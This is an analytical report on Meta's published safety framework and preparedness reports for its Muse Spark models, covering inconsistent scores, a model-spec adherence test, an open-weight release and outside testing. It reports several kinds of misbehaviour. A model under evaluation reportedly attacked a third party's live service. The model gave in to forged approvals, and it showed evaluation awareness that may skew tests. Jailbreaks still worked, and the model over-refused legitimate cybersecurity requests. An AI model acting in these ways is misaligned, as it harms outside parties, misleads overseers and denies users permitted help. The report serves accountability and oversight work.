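- The April scorecard compares Muse Spark on these steps with three open models called only A, B and C. Model A scored higher than Muse Spark on the biological steps, 56.3 against 50.0 percent. Meta may not have wanted to point malicious users to a capable model that anyone can download, but the scorecard does not say so.
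- The April scorecard has a test for reward hacking, in which Muse Spark scored a perfect 0.0. The July scorecard has none.

Meta explains omissions better in the June report. It says it ran only the tests on which longer reasoning should make a difference in a chat product. It also says it assumed that Contemplating's ability to carry out cyberattacks was the same as Muse Spark's, because users of the chat product could not connect the tools that such attacks need.

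### Scores that changed between reports

In July Meta renamed the original model Muse Spark 1.0 and used it as a baseline, but some of its scores differ from those published in April:

| Test | April report | July report | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT v2 (successful attacks) | 44.6% | 25.2% | Yes, in a footnote |
| BioDesign Tools (average score) | 46.2 | 39.2 | None with the result |
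| Flattery test (undue agreement) | 62.9% | 57.9% | None with the result |

StrongREJECT v2 measures how often an attacker can get the model to answer forbidden requests. Another AI model judges the answers, and Meta had improved this judge so that it mistook fewer answers for violations. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell too, from 81.7 to 51.0 percent, as one would expect if the judge had changed.

BioDesign Tools tests whether a model can use scientific software for tasks such as protein design. Gemini's score on it rose from 59.5 to 62.4 while Muse Spark's fell, so a uniform change in scoring cannot explain the difference. Version 1.1 improved by 9.0 points over Muse Spark's April figure and by 16.0 over its July figure. The revision makes the new model's increase in dangerous capability look larger, so there is no sign that Meta was trying to understate it.

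The July scorecard shows version 1.1 wrongly refusing 5.7 percent of legitimate cybersecurity requests, down from 11.0 percent for the original. A chart later in the report puts the figure at 10.1 percent, or 11.7 percent with all safeguards on. The 5.7 is probably a mistake, because the rates for the other three models are identical in both places, and 5.7 is also version 1.1's score for successful attacks in a nearby chart. The error does not affect the risk ratings, but it makes version 1.1 look better than the chart does, where false refusals barely improved.

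### The model spec

Meta also promised to publish a model spec, which describes how it intends its frontier models to behave. The spec is to cover honesty, following instructions, accepting shutdown and not seeking power by coercion, among other things. Once it is public, Meta will test how well each model adheres to it and report the results. The Framework sets no date for publishing the spec, so Meta can delay its duty to report adherence by delaying the spec.

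The July report contains something close to an adherence test. Meta tested Muse Spark 1.1 against a set of principles that overlaps with the planned spec, including staying under Meta's oversight, being honest and not helping anyone gain unaccountable power. AI models playing users pressured Muse Spark 1.1 to break each principle, and another model judged the results.

Meta reports violations in 19.47 percent of scenarios overall. The rate was highest, at 32.4 percent, for faithfulness to users' wishes. In the most serious cases, the model typically refused several times, then gave in after someone showed it a forged approval. Because Meta designed the scenarios to provoke failures and ran each one six times, these rates do not measure how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use.

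Meta gives a total of 437 scenarios, but the categories in its table add up to 303, and the overall rate matches 59 violations out of 303. Meta does not account for the other 134 scenarios.

This test would not fulfil the promise even with correct totals. The judge used full definitions of each requirement, but Meta gives only short descriptions in that section and does not refer to a published spec. Readers can therefore see how often the judge found a violation but cannot check its verdicts against the rules it applied.

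## Updates after release, and what outsiders found

In section 2.2.2 of the Framework, Meta promises to update a published report "promptly" when a change in circumstances "materially alters our previous risk assessment". Its two examples of such a change are a major incident involving the model and a deployment that gives the model more "affordances" (possibilities for action and use), such as a move from a closed to an open release.

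Meta does not say how many days "promptly" means. Under the general rule, no update is due until Meta itself reassesses the risk and changes its conclusion. The examples are firmer, because Meta wrote that it "would update" a report in those cases, but it does not define "major". In a separate passage on incident response, Meta says it reports "critical" incidents "as appropriate", without defining "critical" or saying who receives the reports.

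The duty to update applies only to existing reports, so if Muse Glimmer, which never had a report, were involved in an incident, Meta would have nothing to update. Meta also does not promise to announce updates or list what changed, so a reader who wants to catch a revision has to keep a dated copy of each report and compare it with the current one.

Meta does not promise to publish anything about models that only its own staff use. It says it will regularly assess the catastrophic risk from internal use and, "as appropriate", give the relevant authorities a summary called an internal-use risk report. The summary will draw on monitoring and on tests for threats specific to internal use. Meta also promises expedited updates if it sees an "unprecedentedly rapid" increase in dangerous capabilities. The public cannot tell whether Meta has ever sent such a report, though there is a case for confidentiality,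 since a frank account of weak points in Meta's internal controls would help an intruder.

### The August incident

The first of Meta's two examples became relevant on 5 August, when news emerged that a Meta model had attacked a real company's service during a cybersecurity evaluation Meta was running with the firm Irregular. According to the *Muse Spark 1.1* page of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of incidents involving AI, a misconfigured test environment reportedly gave the model unintended internet access, and the model then exploited a vulnerability in a third party's service. The model was reportedly Muse Spark 1.1, but Meta had not publicly confirmed this or the fuller account of what happened inside the affected company.

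There are good reasons to think the incident called for an update. In July, Meta had only laboratory evidence of what Muse Spark 1.1 could do as an attacker. If the identification is right, the model has since successfully attacked a live service. The incident also bears on loss of control, a domain in which Meta had rated the model "moderate or lower". Meta watches two means of control in that domain, one of which is its ability to evaluate a model before deployment, and in this case the evaluation itself reached an outside company.

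The main argument against an update is that the model got internet access through the misconfiguration, so the incident does not show that the model can break out of a sound test environment. Meta also typically tests capabilities on a version without safeguards. If it did so here, the incident mainly concerns the rating before safeguards, and in July Meta already could not rule out "high" for cybersecurity. The database entry also does not specify the flaw that the model exploited. Exploiting an old, well-known flaw in neglected software would be much weaker evidence of skill than finding a new one in a well-defended service.

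Based on the known facts, Meta seems to have owed an update. A model breaking into an uninvolved company is a major incident in the ordinary sense, and even a short note explaining why the ratings still held would have been enough. It is unclear whether Meta called the incident major or has revised the July report. The copy dated 9 July predates the disclosure.

If Meta ran the test before 9 July, the July report may have been incomplete when it was published, because the Framework requires reports to include risks observed in earlier deployments, including internal ones. Whether a test with an outside firm counts as a deployment is debatable.

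The incident should also affect Meta's assessments of later models, because the Framework's analysis of residual risk includes reported incidents from "other relevant models". Even if Meta never revises the July preparedness report, the next one should show how Meta took the incident into account.

### The open release of Muse Spark

Meta's second example, a move from closed to open release, has also happened. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2* reported that when Meta released Muse Glimmer in August, it said Muse Spark 1.2 would get an open version too. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance with its new Muse Spark* (2026) reported that the weights came out on 15 October under the name Muse Spark Open. Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) cites a trade-press report that the model is based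 on version 1.2, with extra safety training for use outside Meta's services.

Muse Spark Open is much larger than Muse Glimmer, with 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion for each token. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reported that it can still run on two high-end Apple desktop computers. A small organisation can therefore use it without going through Meta or any other provider.

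This means that the residual ratings of "moderate or lower" that Meta gave its closed models do not carry over to the open one. For biological and chemical risks, Meta relied in April on refusals, on detecting and deterring persistent misuse, and on monitoring users' behaviour over long periods. Meta loses the detection and monitoring systems when it releases the weights. The extra safety training may make refusals harder to remove, but it cannot replace those systems.

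Under version 2 of the Framework, Meta had two reasons to publish something. Its original pledge covers open releases, and it also had a duty to update. Meta probably couldn't use the Glimmer exemption, because a model based on version 1.2 is unlikely to be less capable than the original Muse Spark. If version 1.2 never had its own report, Meta would also have had to cover both the improvement from 1.1 to 1.2 and the release of the weights.

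According to Mint, Meta said that Muse Spark Open had passed release criteria derived from its "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework". Coverage by Mint, CNA and Arab48 did not mention a preparedness report, though one may exist. Without one, the public would know that Meta considered the model safe enough to release, but would have no evidence for judging that decision.

One possible defence of the release is that comparable models were already available to download. If an attacker can already download something stronger, another open model adds less risk. In Meta's published test results, Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 on a coding benchmark, against 85 for the Chinese open model Kimi K3, although it did better on a test of choosing and using tools. But coding scores are poor evidence about biology, where Meta had found the greatest risk. A preparedness report would be the natural place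 to make this argument with the relevant data, because it includes results for comparable models.

Given its published size, Muse Spark Open may well fall outside California's SB 53. By the rule of thumb used above for Glimmer, a model with 42 billion active parameters would need about 400 trillion tokens to reach the act's compute threshold (10^26 ÷ (6 × 42 billion)). Meta probably used far fewer in the main training run, though the estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, which could add a great deal of compute. If SB 53 doesn't cover the model, only Meta's own capability test would make a report due.

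Anyone with enough hardware can now check Meta's claims by running public safety tests on the open model and trying to remove its safeguards. The results would not apply exactly to the closed version 1.2, because of the extra safety training and the other protections Meta puts around its closed models.

### A renamed framework

Meta had used the framework's new name three days earlier, when it released two other models. Its research post *Muse Wonder* (2026), dated 12 October, introduced Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which Meta describes as its most capable models. In *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026), Meta wrote that it releases such models in line with the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, and promised that "a full report with additional safety evaluations" would be available "soon".

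Version 2 would require a report on Muse Wonder, because Meta's most capable models should pass the capability test. The launch was probably also a closed release, since Meta offered the model through Muse Code and its API. A report that comes "soon" will not be "published alongside" the release, as Meta put it in version 2. The announcement directs readers to the research post for how the company tested the models, and its wording suggests that Meta had already published some safety results.

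The new name may mark a third version or only a new title. When Meta last changed the title, in April, it also changed the rules substantially. A reader judging the October releases would therefore need to check whether the renamed document still promises a report for each closed or open release, keeps the duty to update, and explains any differences in its change log. If Meta removed the update duty before 15 October, it had no obligation under section 2.2.2 to update a report for Muse Spark Open.

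### Outside testing in Meta's reports

The best-known outside finding about a Muse model comes from Apollo Research. According to Meta's April report, Apollo found that Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed in any model.

Meta then looked for effects on behaviour and found evidence of them in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which, it reports, concerned dangerous capabilities or launch decisions. The affected tests were mainly external, with publicly available materials, and Meta suggests that this availability may have contributed to the effects. That is plausible, since a model can learn about a public test from its training data. If so, private tests should be less affected, and on Meta's internal tests of dangerous capabilities the model almost never wrote that it suspected it was being evaluated.

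Meta acknowledges that a sufficiently sophisticated model could adjust its answers to make an entire evaluation look credible, and that behavioural tests alone cannot rule this out. On some alignment tests, which examine how the model is inclined to behave, its outputs also mentioned at a "non-negligible" rate that it might be being tested. The loss-of-control rating depends partly on such tests. Meta found no widespread effect on them, but judging that conclusion requires knowing which three evaluations were affected and by how much. The abstract does not name them, so readers can check section 4.1.11 of the report, on evaluation awareness.

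Apollo's result may reflect that Muse Spark is more inclined to write down its suspicions of being tested, rather than that it is unusually good at recognising tests. In Meta's separate measure of prompted evaluation awareness, Muse Spark scored 42.9, close to GPT-5.4 at 43.8 and far below Gemini 3.1 Pro at 90.4. If so, it would be easier to study than a model that recognises a test but doesn't mention it.

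The Framework requires reports to describe the access given to external evaluators. This access affects what Apollo could have found, because an evaluator who reads the chain of thought can notice suspicions that the model leaves out of its final answer. Meta's abstract does not describe Apollo's access. The abstract is also Meta's summary of Apollo's work, so any account by Apollo would be a better source.

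An external team of human testers found "a handful" of working jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its rules. Meta fixed most of them in its assistant before launch, so at least one apparently remained. Muse Spark scored 20.3 on FORTRESS, a third-party benchmark of resistance to harmful requests on which lower scores are better. That was better than Gemini 3.1 Pro (29.8) but worse than GPT-5.4 (14.8) and Claude Opus 4.6 (13.0).

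Meta also used tests that outsiders had designed. One was PropensityBench, which researchers at the University of Maryland and the company Scale AI developed, according to the university's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model*. Meta's own scientists ran the tests. An outside benchmark is harder to tailor to one company's model, but the assessment was not independent because Meta still decides which benchmarks to use and how to present the results.

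These tests are of the models and do not show whether Meta kept its pledge. METR's comparison of company policies cannot show this either, because it dates from December 2025, four months before version 2.

### Who could check future reports

In *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay published on 10 August, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called a balance of power the foundation of safety. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-weights Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026), he wrote that Meta's board of directors was adopting a governance structure that would let it define safety criteria, which Meta would then use to decide whether to release each future model broadly.

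This would go beyond version 2, in which the board only oversees product and regulatory compliance. The officers who rate and approve a model would have to apply criteria set by someone else. But the board is part of Meta, and the public could not check its criteria unless Meta published them. It is unclear whether the criteria that Muse Spark Open met in October came from the board.

Zuckerberg also argued that AI companies should give the government access to new models during training, so that officials can deal with cybersecurity risks earlier. Such access could cover models that Meta delays or uses only internally, which the pledge leaves out. But officials would not necessarily publish what they found.

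On 29 September Meta and five other technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). An external auditor with access to Meta's records could do more to check its reports, by establishing which rule the company applied to Muse Spark 1.2 and 1.3, whether its redactions were justified, and how it assessed the August incident.

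The accord is not legally enforceable, and it is unclear whether Meta has appointed an auditor. About two weeks after signing it, Meta announced Muse Wonder without mentioning an external auditor or the board's criteria.
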